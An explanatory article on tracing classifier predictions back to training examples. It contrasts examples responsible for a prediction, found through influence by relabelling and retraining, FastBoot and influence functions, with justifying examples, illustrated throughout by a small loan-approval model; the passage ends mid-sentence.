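# Training examples that cause a prediction and training examples that justify it

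## What does it mean to explain a prediction by its training examples?

A classifier is a computer program that sorts inputs into classes, such as emails into spam or not spam, or loan applications into "will repay" or "will default". In machine learning, people collect past cases, record the class of each, and run a learning algorithm that produces a sorting rule to fit these records. The rule may be accurate but hard to understand, because it can combine thousands of variables. To find out why it put a particular input in a particular class, someone can study the rule itself or the past cases it was learned from.

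Explaining a prediction by its training examples can mean identifying the examples that caused it or the examples that justify it. Training examples cause a prediction if the model would have predicted something else had their records been different. A training example justifies a prediction if it really belongs to the predicted class, the model also puts it in that class, and an unbroken series of similar inputs, all in that class, links it to the new input. The same example can both cause and justify a prediction, but it may well do only one.

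### A loan classifier

Suppose a bank keeps records of six past loans. Each record shows what share of the borrower's income went on debt payments and whether the borrower repaid. The borrowers at 10, 20 and 30 per cent repaid, and those at 50, 60 and 70 per cent defaulted. Each record is a training example, which consists of an input (the debt share) and a recorded label ("repaid" or "defaulted").

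Fitting a model means choosing the rule that agrees best with the labels. The bank's algorithm considers only rules that predict repayment below some threshold and default above it. It tries the points halfway between neighbouring loans, counts how many of the six loans each threshold gets wrong, and keeps the threshold with the fewest mistakes (the lowest one, if there is a tie). It chooses 40 per cent, which makes no mistakes. Larger models have many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and the algorithm tunes them to reduce a loss, a score of how badly the predictions match the labels. The resulting rule still depends on the records, as it does in the bank's model.

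A new applicant has a debt share of 42 per cent. The model predicts default, so the bank refuses the application. This application is the test example, the input whose prediction we want to explain.

The threshold of 40 per cent is the decision boundary, and it divides all possible applicants into two decision regions, one for each class. With two facts per applicant, the regions are areas on a map and the boundary is a line. The regions can then have irregular shapes, and one class may occupy several separate patches. With a few hundred facts, the regions and boundaries still exist, but nobody can draw them.

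### Two kinds of "what if"

The refused applicant can ask what the model would have predicted if their debt had been smaller. At 39 per cent, it predicts repayment. An input that is close to the test example but in another class is called a counterfactual explanation. Laugel, Lesot and colleagues describe several ways of measuring "close" in *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability* (2019). Some methods look for the other-class input at the shortest straight-line distance, some for the one that changes the fewest features, and some for the one within a set distance that the model most confidently places in the other class. All of these methods vary the input and leave the model unchanged.

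The other "what if" changes the training records instead of the applicant. Suppose the bank discovers that a clerk entered the wrong outcome for the borrower at 50 per cent, who did repay. The bank corrects the label and retrains the model, which means running the algorithm again from the start. The retrained model's best threshold is 55 per cent, so it predicts that the same applicant, at 42 per cent, will repay. Relabelling any one of the other five loans would not have changed the refusal. The loan at 50 per cent is therefore the responsible example, because it has a large influence on this prediction. Influence is the change in a prediction that would result from making a stated change to a training example and retraining.

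Calling an example responsible for a prediction requires stating the change, because different changes to the same example can affect different predictions. If the bank deletes the loan at 50 per cent instead of relabelling it, the threshold moves only to 45. That still reverses the refusal at 42 per cent, but an applicant at 47 per cent would get a loan only if the bank relabelled the example. Kabra, Robie and Branson (2015), in *Understanding Classifier Errors by Examining Influential Neighbors*, compare classifiers trained with the example under each of the two labels. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, mostly consider removing the example or slightly changing its values.

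Koh and Liang also distinguish the two kinds of "what if". They point out that much earlier work took a fixed model and looked at how it produces its predictions, for instance by altering the test input and watching the output. They wanted to explain where the model itself came from, which required tracing a prediction back through the learning algorithm to the training data.

To find the examples that justify a prediction, the bank changes neither its model nor its six records. It looks for justifying examples, which are training examples that the model classifies correctly and that can be connected to the input by a path that stays inside one decision region. For the applicant at 42 per cent, a path can reach the loans at 50, 60 and 70 per cent without crossing the boundary at 40, so all three justify the prediction of default, although only one of them is responsible for it.

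Resemblance alone does not show how a training example affected a prediction, although in an example this small the responsible loan is also the nearest defaulted one. Koh and Liang found this even in a simple model. They trained a logistic regression, a classifier with a straight boundary, to tell handwritten 1s from handwritten 7s, and then measured how each training image affected the prediction for a test image of a 7. Many of the training images of 7s lowered the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. Comparing the images pixel by pixel does not reveal this, because it takes no account of the training.

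### What an applicant, an engineer and an auditor would each ask

The applicant mostly wants to know what to do next. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of what philosophers and psychologists know about explanation, Miller (2017) reports that people who ask why something happened nearly always want to know why it happened *rather than* something else, even when they don't name the alternative. Miller cites Van Bouwel and Weber's classification of these contrasts, which fits the loan case well. "Why did the bank refuse me rather than approve me?" compares two outcomes for the applicant, and a counterfactual explanation answers it directly. "Why did it refuse me and approve my colleague?" compares two people, and the answer depends on how their applications differ and on the boundary between them. "Why did it refuse me this year when it approved me last year?" compares two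 dates. If the applicant's finances haven't changed but the bank has retrained its model in between, the answer is in the records the bank added or changed, and no counterfactual about the applicant will provide it.

A counterfactual explanation can also be bad advice. *Issues with post-hoc counterfactual explanations* (Laugel, Lesot and colleagues, 2019), a short companion paper, gives the case of a customer who learns that the bank would have granted him credit if he earned a negative amount of money. The model may well behave that way for negative incomes, since nothing in its training data constrained it there. An applicant planning to cut her debt to 39 per cent has good reason to ask whether any real borrowers near that figure repaid. She needs justifying examples for the counterfactual, an input that nobody has yet submitted.

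The engineer, by contrast, has to fix the model when it is wrong. Suppose the applicant borrows the money elsewhere and pays it back on time, which shows that the model made a mistake. Kabra and colleagues observe that engineers in this position usually either gather more data or look at the errors and guess. In their example, an image classifier might mistake a ceiling fan for a chair. The error is baffling until one sees that some of the chairs in the training data have fan-shaped bases.

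An engineer can reach three diagnoses of a mistaken loan prediction by looking at influence. If an influential loan has the wrong label, the engineer corrects it. If no loan has much influence on the prediction, the records probably contain nobody like this applicant, and the bank should collect more such cases. If many loans of both classes are influential and all their labels are right, the facts on file may be too few to separate good borrowers from bad ones in this part of the data, and the engineer needs a new feature, perhaps the length of time in the current job. Justifying examples would be a poor tool for any of this, because they are by definition loans that the model already gets right, and a list of them doesn't show which records to change.

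An auditor or regulator may want to know whether past cases support a refusal, and have no interest in improving the model. She should then ask for justifying examples. If the model refuses an applicant from a part of the map where no borrower ever defaulted, the bank has no past case to show her, however accurate the model is overall. But an auditor who suspects that one branch recorded late payments as defaults needs the responsible examples, as the engineer does, to find out how those records affected later decisions.

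### Where the contrast comes from

The contrast between responsible and justifying examples goes back to Laugel and colleagues, who were worried about post-hoc explanations. Post-hoc methods explain a finished model without retraining it, usually by feeding it new inputs and observing the outputs. They typically have no access to the training data, so they cannot distinguish whether the model's behaviour on a given input reflects that data or is an accident of the fitting, which Laugel and colleagues call an artifact.

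They show how easily artifacts arise with two classifiers trained on a two-dimensional version of the iris dataset, a standard collection of flower measurements. Both were right on 78 per cent of the test examples, but one had a small island of one class inside another class's region, and the other assigned a class to a corner of the input space far from any training data. These artifacts may do little harm to predictions, and a classifier has to give some answer for inputs unlike those it has seen. But an explanation that relies on one can do more harm. They give the example of a physician using a diagnostic tool, for whom an explanation with no existing medical cases behind it would be useless and possibly dangerous.

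Their remedy is to require a connection to real, correctly classified training examples. They look for instances "correctly being predicted to belong to the same class for similar reasons". They distinguish this from the older project of identifying the instances "responsible" for a prediction, which they say Kabra and colleagues attempted. They also note that Kabra and colleagues rely on retraining to bring in a notion of causality, which takes that approach outside the post-hoc setting.

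Laugel and colleagues say little more on the subject. They ran no experiment to compare the two sets of examples on the same predictions, and their definition covers only counterfactual explanations, although the same test works for any input, as it did for the applicant at 42 per cent. The test also doesn't fully support the phrase "for similar reasons". A path inside one decision region shows that the model gives the same class all the way along, but the model's reasons may differ between the two ends if the region is large and winding.

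### The wider sense of "justification"

The literature on explanation also uses the word "justification" in another sense. Miller takes his definition from Biran and Cotton's (2017) survey, *Explanation and justification in machine learning*. A justification, on this definition, explains why a decision is good, but does not necessarily aim to describe how the decision was actually made. For example, a loan officer could justify the refusal by saying that people with heavy debts often struggle to repay. That might be a sound reason to refuse even if the model had in fact relied on the applicant's postcode.

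Lawyers use "justification" in a similar sense but relate it to explanation differently. According to *The Case Against Explainability* (2023), an explanation identifies the main factors that led to a decision, while a justification also shows why the decision is right and just, so an explanation is part of a justification. By this definition, the loan officer's remark about heavy debts would not count as a justification, because it leaves out the factor that led to the refusal.

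Miller points out a risk in the looser usage. If an explanation is meant to win a person's trust, its designer may come to care more about persuading her that the decision was correct than about telling her what caused it, even though she wants to understand the decision.

From here on, "justify" has only the narrow meaning that Laugel and colleagues gave it. As in the wider sense, an example can justify a prediction without having helped produce it, but the narrow sense is otherwise much more modest. Whether a justifying example exists is a fact about a model and its training data, which anyone with access to both can try to check. It does not depend on whether the bank's lending policy is fair, whether the refusal is wise, or even whether the prediction is true. The three defaulted loans justify the prediction that the applicant at 42 per cent would default, even though she went on to repay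 her loan elsewhere.

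## How does retraining with altered labels find the responsible examples?

The bank has only six loans, so it can find the responsible example by relabelling each one in turn and retraining. Kabra and colleagues turned this procedure into a definition of influence that works for any classifier. They had built JAABA, a program that biologists use to train classifiers to recognise animal behaviour in video. Some of their training sets held 26,000 examples, and retraining for each one would keep a biologist waiting too long. They therefore used a measure of how similar two examples are as a quick substitute.

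### The definition

Let x be the test example, x′ a training example and T the training data. A classifier h gives x the value 1 for one class (say, "will repay") and 0 for the other. Kabra and colleagues make two versions of the data. T₁ is T plus x′ with the label 1, and T₀ is T plus x′ with the label 0. The influence of x′ on x is

J(x′ → x) = E[h(x) | T₁] − E[h(x) | T₀]

E stands for an average over all the reasonable classifiers that the algorithm could learn from that version of the data. An average is necessary because training often involves chance and many classifiers may fit the same data about equally well. If J is 1, the model always gives x the same class that x′ was given in training. If J is 0, the label of x′ makes no difference on average. If J is negative, putting x′ in one class makes the model more likely to put x in the other.

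This formula adds an example, whereas relabelling changes an existing one, and the two can give different answers. Suppose the bank keeps its defaulted loan at 50 per cent and adds another loan at 50 per cent marked "repaid". Because the two loans have opposite labels, thresholds of 40 and 55 now make one mistake each. The bank's algorithm breaks ties by choosing the lower threshold, so the applicant at 42 per cent is still refused, and the formula gives the loan no influence. But if the bank first removes the loan at 50 and then puts it back under each label, the threshold is 40 when the loan is marked "defaulted" and 55 when it is marked "repaid", and J is 1. The formula therefore matches relabelling only if T leaves out x′. Kabra and colleagues don't say that it does, but the next step of their argument requires it.

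### From influence to distance

Their shortcut starts from the version space, an idea from active learning, which is the study of which examples a person should label next. The version space is the set of all classifiers, of the kind the algorithm considers, that get every training example right. Without the loan at 50, the bank's records contain three repaid loans, at 10, 20 and 30 per cent, and two defaults, at 60 and 70. Every threshold between 30 and 60 classifies all five correctly, so the version space is that interval.

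Kabra and colleagues define the distance D(x, x′) as the share of the version space that puts x and x′ in different classes. Only thresholds between 42 and 45 separate the applicant at 42 per cent from a new loan at 45 per cent. These thresholds cover 3 of the version space's 30 points, so the distance is 0.1.

To connect this distance with influence, divide the version space V into V₁, the classifiers that give x′ the label 1, and V₀, those that give it 0. A classifier in V₁ disagrees about the pair when it gives x a 0, and a classifier in V₀ disagrees when it gives x a 1. Counting up the disagreements gives

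D(x, x′) = [ Σ over V₁ of (1 − h(x)) + Σ over V₀ of h(x) ] / |V|

Adding x′ to the data with the label 1 rules out exactly the classifiers in V₀ and leaves V₁. If training is equally likely to produce any of the classifiers that remain, the average of h(x) over V₁ is the first term of J, and the average over V₀ is the second. Kabra and colleagues then assume that V₁ and V₀ each make up about half of V. The sums become averages, and

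D(x, x′) ≈ ½ [ 1 − (average of h(x) over V₁) + (average of h(x) over V₀) ] = ½ (1 − J)

The loan at 45 lies in the middle of the interval, so the assumption holds and the formula should be exact. Thresholds from 45 to 60 all predict that the applicant at 42 will repay, so their average prediction is 1. Of the thresholds from 30 to 45, only those above 42 predict repayment, so their average is 0.2. J is therefore 0.8, and half of 1 − 0.8 gives the distance of 0.1.

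An example at distance 0 has the greatest possible influence, and one at distance ½ has none. Beyond ½, influence is negative, so the most distant examples push x the opposite way.

The assumption of equal halves limits this method to training examples near the decision boundary, as Kabra and colleagues acknowledge. They defend the assumption by arguing that these examples are the most likely to have wrong labels. If the halves are only modestly unequal, the formula is still roughly right. Two thirds of the acceptable thresholds put the bank's own loan at 50 among the defaults, and its true distance from the applicant is 0.27, while the formula gives 0.20. Far from the boundary the formula fails, because the model can treat two examples alike without its prediction for either depending on the other's label. No acceptable threshold separates the loan at 10 per cent from an applicant at 20,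 so their distance is 0, which should mean maximal influence. Yet if the bank relabels the loan at 10 as a default and retrains, the best threshold is still 40 and the applicant at 20 still gets a loan.

### Bootstrap, BoostBoot and FastBoot

Real data rarely allow a perfect classifier, so Kabra and colleagues widen the version space to include every classifier that is nearly as accurate as the best one. They sample from this set by bootstrapping, training a classifier on each of many random subsamples of the training data. Each classifier gives an example a score whose sign determines the class and whose size reflects confidence. Their Bootstrap distance is the average difference between the two examples' scores across these classifiers. It works for any type of classifier but requires training a great many of them.

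The other two distances rely on how boosting works. The JAABA documentation page *Evaluating a Behavior Classifier* explains that boosting combines many simple rules, most of them not very accurate, into one accurate rule. JAABA's simple rules are decision stumps, each of which compares a single feature with a threshold. The bank's entire model is one decision stump. A boosted classifier gives each stump a weight and adds up the weighted votes to get the score.

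Two examples can therefore get the same score for different reasons. One fly may be classified as chasing mainly because of its speed, and another mainly because of its distance from the fly in front. A slightly different training set could change the rules about speed and make the two scores differ. This is much less likely if every rule gives the two flies the same vote. BoostBoot therefore compares votes instead of scores. It adds up the weights of the rules that vote differently on the two examples, and averages the result over classifiers trained on different subsamples.

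FastBoot gets rid of the subsamples. In each round, ordinary boosting picks the stump with the smallest weighted error on the training examples, then shifts weight towards the examples the classifier still gets wrong. FastBoot keeps the best N stumps in each round and divides the weight among them. Ordinary boosting might well have picked the runners-up from a slightly different subsample, so they stand in for the classifiers that BoostBoot would have trained. One training run produces the whole pool of stumps, after which a user can look up the nearest training examples for any video frame within seconds.

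Leo Breiman had earlier measured the proximity of two examples in a random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees, by counting the trees that sort both into the same final group. Kabra and colleagues point out that nobody had shown that examples close in this sense influence each other. They set out to test whether their own distances had that property.

### How well does distance predict influence?

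Their data came from a genetic study that Branson, Kabra and colleagues describe in *JAABA*. The study produced more than 20,000 fifteen-minute videos, each of a group of 20 flies, from about 2,200 genetic lines. The test used twelve sets of labelled frames from these videos, one for each behaviour, such as chasing, jumping or walking backwards. Each set had between 1,300 and 26,000 frames, and the program used thousands of features to represent each frame.

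For each behaviour, Kabra and colleagues picked 760 training examples and 1,140 test examples, which makes 866,400 pairs. They measured the influence within each pair by actual retraining, and so obtained a standard against which to compare the distances. The measurement departs from the definition in several ways, which Kabra and colleagues set out in a supplement. They replaced the classes 1 and 0 with the continuous scores. For each training example they trained 10 classifiers with the label 1 and 10 with the label 0, adding some randomness to the choice of rules, and they counted an example as influential if

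(μ₁ − μ₀) / √(σ₁² + σ₀²) > 2

Here μ₁ and σ₁ are the average and standard deviation of the test example's scores from the ten classifiers trained with label 1, and μ₀ and σ₀ are the same for label 0. The score had to rise by more than two combined standard deviations, so that chance variation in training would rarely be mistaken for influence.

Because the formula keeps its sign, an example that pushed x towards the opposite class did not count as influential, however large its effect, though such examples can matter. Koh and Liang studied a neural network that classified images as dogs or fish. Some of the training images that most helped it recognise a particular fish were dogs that it represented very differently from that fish, so a list of the most similar examples would leave them out.

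Kabra and colleagues then checked how well each distance separated influential pairs from the rest, using the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a randomly picked influential pair has a smaller distance than a randomly picked pair without influence. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect measure 1. For comparison, they included three older or simpler distances. The first compares votes as BoostBoot does, but uses the rules of a single, ordinary boosted classifier. L1 distance adds up the differences between two examples feature by feature, without using the classifier. LDA, or linear discriminant analysis, places all examples along the one line that best separates the classes and measures the distance along it.

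| Distance | Classifiers trained | Mean area under the ROC curve, 12 behaviours |
|---|---|---|
| BoostBoot | 50 | 0.900 |
| FastBoot | 1 | 0.898 |
| Votes within one ordinary boosted classifier | 1 | 0.896 |
| Bootstrap | 500 | 0.846 |
| L1 | 0 | 0.723 |
| LDA | 1 | 0.490 |

FastBoot clearly beat L1 distance, a plain measure of resemblance, scoring 0.947 to 0.896 for flies pivoting on their centre and, by a much wider margin, 0.871 to 0.559 for attempted copulation. Kabra and colleagues suspect that irrelevant features distort the L1 distance but have little effect on a boosted classifier.

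However, FastBoot beat the ordinary boosted classifier by only 0.002, doing better on seven behaviours, worse on four and the same on one. So the version space, which motivated the construction, added almost nothing here. Checking whether the rules of one finished classifier treat the two examples alike worked nearly as well. The Bootstrap distance follows the derivation more directly than FastBoot does, but it did much worse. Kabra and colleagues attribute this to having too few classifiers, even with 500. It may also matter that Bootstrap compares final scores, which can agree for different reasons. Kabra and colleagues give much the same explanation for the failure of LDA.

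All of these figures measure a magnified effect. To make the influence of a single example detectable above the noise, Kabra and colleagues raised its weight to 15 per cent of the total for its class. In a class of 1,000 equally weighted examples, this is like adding well over a hundred copies of one frame. In the bank example, adding one loan at 50 per cent marked "repaid" left the refusal unchanged, but adding two would move the threshold to 55 and reverse it. An example that is influential at 15 per cent of the weight may therefore have no detectable influence at its ordinary weight. The areas in the table measure how well a distance predicts which examples could sway a prediction if they had far more weight than they do.

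### Flipping the labels of the neighbours

In another experiment, Kabra and colleagues used ordinary weights and held back 5 per cent of each training set. The classifier got about 4,000 of the held-back frames wrong across all twelve behaviours. For each of these frames, they took the 25 training examples with the opposite label that were nearest according to FastBoot, flipped their labels and trained a new classifier. They then measured how far the frame's score had moved in the right direction, on a scale where 1 corresponds to a high-confidence prediction.

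With FastBoot, the median improvement ranged from 0.23 for chasing to 0.77 for crabwalking (walking sideways). With 25 examples picked at random, it ranged from 0.06 to 0.23. Averaged over the twelve behaviours, the medians were about 0.52 for FastBoot, 0.42 for L1 distance and 0.14 for random choice. Kabra and colleagues call FastBoot's improvement much larger than with either alternative, which is fair for random choice but overstates the difference from L1. For jumping, the FastBoot and L1 medians were 0.43 and 0.40.

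The prediction can improve even if all 25 labels were correct, because flipping the labels of 25 correctly labelled neighbours would also move a frame towards the other class. A biologist who changed correct labels would damage the data. The improvement also does not show which of the 25 examples was responsible. A more direct approach is to look for a small set of labels whose change would correct the prediction. Koh and Liang credit Cadamuro and colleagues (2016) with solving this problem for two kinds of statistical model with continuous labels.

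A later study gives some reason to think that similarity measures work better for groups of examples than for single ones. In *Adapting and Evaluating Influence-Estimation Methods for Gradient-Boosted Decision Trees*, Brophy, Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) studied a popular method related to boosted stumps, in which each simple rule is a decision tree that sorts examples into groups called leaves. They compared eight ways of ranking training examples by influence, using 22 datasets and four widely used programs. In one test, they took 100 test examples per dataset, changed the labels of the highest-ranked 0.1 to 2 per cent of the training data, retrained the model and measured how much worse the model's predictions became.

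TreeSim, one of the eight methods, is based on much the same idea as FastBoot and Breiman's proximity. It ranks training examples by how often they share a leaf with the test example, gives more weight to small leaves, and gives a positive sign to examples with the same label as the test example. It was among the better methods in the relabelling test. LeafRefit did best. It keeps the trees' branches fixed and recalculates only the leaf values under the altered label, but it is too slow for large datasets, where TreeSim and a related similarity method were good alternatives. Retraining the whole model for one altered example at a time, which is the procedure that defines influence, did consistently badly.

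Brophy and colleagues found the reason in experiments that removed examples instead of relabelling them. Full retraining identified the single example whose removal did the most damage, as it must by definition. But removing the two top-ranked examples did less damage, on average, than removing the first alone. Removing one example can change the questions on which the trees branch, and removing another can cancel that change. When they recalculated the ranking after every removal, full retraining improved but still did worse than the methods that hold the branches fixed. They conclude that for groups of examples it is better to ignore these structural changes and concentrate on similarity to the test example.

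Flipping 25 labels at once also tested groups of examples, so it probably showed FastBoot at its best. Brophy and colleagues' results give less support to the claim that similarity approximates the influence of one example. Their rankings by full retraining correlated little with those of any other method, including TreeSim. Kabra and colleagues found much closer agreement, perhaps because the extra weight on each example made its effect large compared with accidental changes in the rules. The two studies also used different rules and data, and neither group repeated the other's test.

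### Finding bad labels in practice

Retraining with altered labels was meant to help biologists repair their classifiers. People find it hard to label behaviour consistently, and JAABA's documentation page *Training a Behavior Classifier* warns that inconsistent labels make the learning algorithm perform worse, because most of its training then goes toward distinguishing frames that look alike. Kabra and colleagues had this problem while labelling "body-turns", in which a fly stops and then pivots. Their idea of a body-turn changed as they worked, and they gave opposite labels to very similar frames.

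FastBoot describes a tool added to JAABA that lets a user pick a misclassified frame and see the nearest training examples of each class. The researchers usually found a wrong label among the 20 nearest frames. Over the clean-up, they removed 95 labelled frames from a training set of 2,854 and added 125. They then trained a new classifier on the revised set, ran it and the old one on new videos, and labelled frames on which the two disagreed. On these frames, the error rate was 80 per cent for the old classifier and 20 per cent for the new one.

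These two rates had to add up to 100. There are only two classes, so whenever the classifiers disagree exactly one of them is right. The result means that the new classifier won four disputes out of five, and leaves open how often either was wrong overall. All of the gain came from body-turns that the old classifier had missed. The share of real body-turns that the classifier missed fell from 83 to 17 per cent, while the share of other frames that it mistook for body-turns rose from 47 to 53 per cent. (The paper gives 211 frames with body-turns and 2,109 without, but the overall rates work out only if these two numbers are the other way round.)

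The clean-up is evidence that the whole procedure works, but it doesn't show how much FastBoot contributed. Kabra and colleagues didn't compare the clean-up with an equally long session in which someone reviewed frames chosen by L1 distance, or added 125 new labels without looking at neighbours.

FastBoot also helped with errors that had other causes. A classifier for "righting" (a fly getting back on its feet) misclassified 171 of its own training frames. Kabra and colleagues used the distance to group these frames and compared the largest group, of 27, with the 10 nearest frames of real righting. The best single threshold on any of the 21,000 features still made eight mistakes in separating the two sets, so this classifier needed a better description of the flies rather than better labels. For two other behaviours, they looked at a genetic line on which the classifier did badly and found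 that an unusually large share of its predicted positives lay far from any positive training example. The remedy there was to label more frames from such flies.

Kabra and colleagues also tried the method on 28 insect categories from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The labels were crowdsourced, which is unreliable for distinctions that require an entomologist. Many ladybirds were labelled "leaf beetle", and many damselflies "dragonfly". When Kabra and colleagues sorted the supposed leaf beetles by their FastBoot distance from the ladybirds, the mislabelled ladybirds appeared near the top, and the same approach worked for damselflies. L1 distance and LDA did much worse. A simpler method, sorting images by how badly a classifier scored them when it had not trained on them, did almost as well as FastBoot. But FastBoot could also show a reviewer the neighbours of a doubtful image.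 In several cases the neighbours shared little with the misclassified insect except the background, which suggested that the classifier was relying on the background.

### Retraining as the standard, similarity as the tool

The definition of influence and the experiments that tested the distances rely on retraining, but the tool that biologists use in JAABA doesn't. Laugel and colleagues' distinction between this approach and post-hoc explanation, which is based on retraining, therefore doesn't apply to the tool. FastBoot trains once, with a modified boosting algorithm, and then only compares the votes of fixed rules. The variant that uses one ordinary boosted classifier did almost as well, and it requires neither retraining nor a change to the training algorithm. It does need the finished model's rules and the training examples, so someone who can only feed inputs to a black box can't use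 it.

A practical influence score may therefore be a learned similarity, which measures how alike two examples are in the features that the classifier learned to use. Such a score is only indirect evidence of cause and effect. When FastBoot lists a frame as the nearest neighbour of a mistake, the evidence that the frame's label caused the mistake is that near neighbours tended to be influential in earlier tests, which used other frames and magnified weights. That is good enough for a biologist who wants a shortlist of labels to check by eye, since a wrong label is worth correcting whether or not it caused this particular error.

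An auditor can use similarity to narrow thousands of training records down to a few dozen that may have led to a refusal. But similarity alone doesn't establish that a disputed record was responsible. To establish that, someone has to change the record's label, keep its ordinary weight, and retrain the model.

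## Can the effect of changed labels be estimated without retraining?

For many models, the effect of changed labels can be estimated roughly without retraining. If a small change in the training data always produces a small change in the fitted parameters, calculus can be used to estimate from the trained model how retraining would change them. Statisticians developed the formula, called an influence function, in the 1970s and 1980s to find the records that most affected a regression, and Koh and Liang brought it into machine learning. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025), a review, presents it as a practical substitute for retraining once per example. The estimate works best for a single example and is less reliable for the sets of labels that usually have to be changed to reverse a prediction.

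### Removing an example

Let θ stand for all the model's parameters and z for a training example with input x and label y. L(z, θ) is the loss on that example. Training looks for the parameters that minimise the average loss over all N examples:

R(θ) = (1/N) Σ L(zᵢ, θ)

The best parameters, written θ̂, minimize R. The gradient of a function, written ∇, lists its slope with respect to each parameter. Every slope is zero at the lowest point of a smooth function, so ∇R(θ̂) = 0. The rest of the derivation follows from this equation, called the first-order condition.

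Now give one example a small extra weight ε. Training minimises R(θ) + εL(z, θ) instead, and the best parameters move to θ̂ + Δ. The slopes must be zero there too:

∇R(θ̂ + Δ) + ε∇L(z, θ̂ + Δ) = 0

If ε is small, Δ is small as well, and the first term is close to ∇R(θ̂) + HΔ. H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that records how fast each slope of R changes as each parameter moves. Since ∇R(θ̂) is zero, only HΔ is left. In the second term, using θ̂ in place of θ̂ + Δ makes a difference of about ε times Δ, which is small enough to ignore. This leaves

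HΔ + ε∇L(z, θ̂) ≈ 0, so Δ ≈ −εH⁻¹∇L(z, θ̂)

where H⁻¹ is the inverse of H. Each example has a weight of 1/N in the average, so removing z means setting ε to −1/N:

shift from removal ≈ (1/N) H⁻¹∇L(z, θ̂)

The derivation assumes that R is smooth and has a single lowest point, and that training has reached it. The bank's threshold rule doesn't qualify, because relabelling a loan either leaves the threshold alone or makes it jump. Logistic regression does qualify. Koh and Liang trained one on 55,000 images of handwritten digits, picked a test image that it got wrong, and removed each of the 500 most influential training images in turn. The estimated changes in loss closely matched the changes after retraining. (Deep neural networks break the assumptions, and the estimates can then fail.)

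They also showed that the formula can find responsible examples that couldn't be found by inspecting the model's parameters. They trained a logistic regression to predict which diabetic patients would be readmitted to hospital, and left only four children in the training data, three of whom had been readmitted. The model misjudged many children in the test set. Its weight for being a child was unremarkable, since 14 of the 127 features had larger weights. But for one misjudged child, the four training children were each 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patient.

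### Changing its label

To relabel an example, take its weight of 1/N away from the old version (x, y) and give it to a new version (x, y′). Both steps use the formula for Δ, and adding them gives

shift from relabelling ≈ −(1/N) H⁻¹[∇L((x, y′), θ̂) − ∇L((x, y), θ̂)]

Koh and Liang point out that the weight can move gradually from a training example with its old label to the same example with its new one, so calculus can be applied even though the label itself can only be one class or the other. They did not test the formula on discrete changes such as this one.

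Logistic regression makes the difference between the two interventions easy to see. Let the labels be 0 and 1. The model computes a score θᵀx, the sum of the features times their parameters, and turns it into a probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θᵀx)) that the label is 1. The score is also known as the log-odds. It is zero when p is one half, and positive when the model favours class 1. The loss is −log p if the label is 1 and −log(1 − p) if it is 0. In both cases the gradient works out as (p − y)x, the error in the fitted probability times the input. Substituting this into the two formulas gives

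shift from removal ≈ (1/N) H⁻¹(p − y)x

shift from relabelling ≈ (1/N) H⁻¹(y′ − y)x

In the second formula, p cancels out. The two shifts point in the same direction, since p − y and y′ − y always have the same sign. But y′ − y is always 1 or −1, while p − y can be close to 0, so relabelling an example moves the model 1/|p − y| times as far as removing it. If the model's prediction is within 0.05 of the label, relabelling moves the model at least 20 times as far. If the label is wrong and the model confidently predicts the other label, |p − y| is close to 1 and the two interventions have almost the same effect.

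### Why the two interventions rank examples differently

Suppose the bank now has 600 loans, a hundred at each of its six debt shares, with the same outcomes as before, and fits a logistic regression in which 1 means "repaid". It adds a penalty on steep slopes, because the two classes separate perfectly and the slope would otherwise grow forever. With the right penalty, the log-odds of repayment come out as 40 minus the debt share, divided by 10. The applicant at 42 per cent has log-odds of −0.2, or a 45 per cent chance of repaying, so the bank still refuses. The formulas give these estimates of how far one defaulted loan can raise her log-odds:

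| Debt share of the loan | Fitted probability of repayment | Rise if removed | Rise if relabelled | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.27 | 0.0040 | 0.0150 | 3.7 |
| 60% | 0.12 | 0.0019 | 0.0156 | 8.4 |
| 70% | 0.05 | 0.0008 | 0.0162 | 21 |

Removing a loan at 50 per cent has five times the effect of removing one at 70, but relabelling the loan at 70 has slightly more effect than relabelling the one at 50. The model already predicts that borrowers at 70 per cent will default, so deleting the record of one who did changes it little. Relabelling that borrower as having repaid changes the model a good deal, because the new label contradicts its prediction.

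In the formulas, the rise in the applicant's log-odds from relabelling depends only on xₜᵀH⁻¹x, where xₜ is the applicant's input. This product measures how strongly a change made at x carries over to xₜ. For removal, the same product is multiplied by the error |p − y|. In their study of handwritten 1s and 7s, Koh and Liang plotted the removal formula with and without the error term to show that the term is needed. Without it, many training images got high scores although removing them would hardly matter. But apart from a constant factor, the formula without the error term is the formula for relabelling, so the high scores correctly indicate, to first order, that relabelling those images would have a large effect.

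The difference between the effects of relabelling and removing an example depends on the loss. *IMPACT* (2026), a method for finding anomalies in time series when the training data are partly contaminated, uses a loss for which relabelling an example has exactly −2 times the influence of increasing its weight. Removing it has −1 times that influence, so relabelling always has twice the effect of removal, and ranking the examples by either effect gives the same order.

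For logistic regression, there is reason to prefer removal scores when looking for wrong labels, because the error term raises the scores of examples that the model fits badly, which often include mislabelled ones. Koh and Liang flipped 10 per cent of the labels in a collection of emails and ranked the emails by how much removing each one would increase the loss on that same email. Checking the emails in this order would have found the flipped labels sooner than starting with those with the highest loss. In *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (2026), most of the deliberately flipped labels among handwritten digits and chest X-rays also had scores indicating that they were harmful to predictions the model got wrong. A high relabelling score is weaker evidence of a mistake. The loans at 70 per cent have the highest scores in the table, but all their labels are correct.

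Relabelling scores are more useful when someone already suspects an example is mislabelled and needs to choose a new label. *Towards Robust Influence Functions with Flat Validation Minima* (2025) proposes estimating how each possible class for a training example would affect the loss on a separate set of clean data, then choosing the class that is estimated to reduce that loss most.

### The smallest set of labels

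No single loan in the table comes close to raising the applicant's log-odds by 0.2, so none of the 600 is responsible for the refusal by itself. Yang, Xu and Yu (2023), in *Relabeling Minimal Training Subset to Flip a Prediction*, look instead for the smallest set of training examples whose relabeling would reverse a prediction. They have contested decisions in mind. For example, an author whose paper an automated reviewer has rejected could ask for this set, and would have a case for reconsideration if its labels were wrong.

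Their algorithm estimates, for each training example, how far relabelling it would move the predicted probability for the test example. It sorts the training examples, starting with those whose relabelling would move the prediction furthest towards the other class. It then adds up the estimated changes in that order until the total is enough to move the prediction across the threshold, and returns the examples counted so far. If the list runs out first, it returns nothing.

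The estimate for a whole set S is the sum of the estimates for its members:

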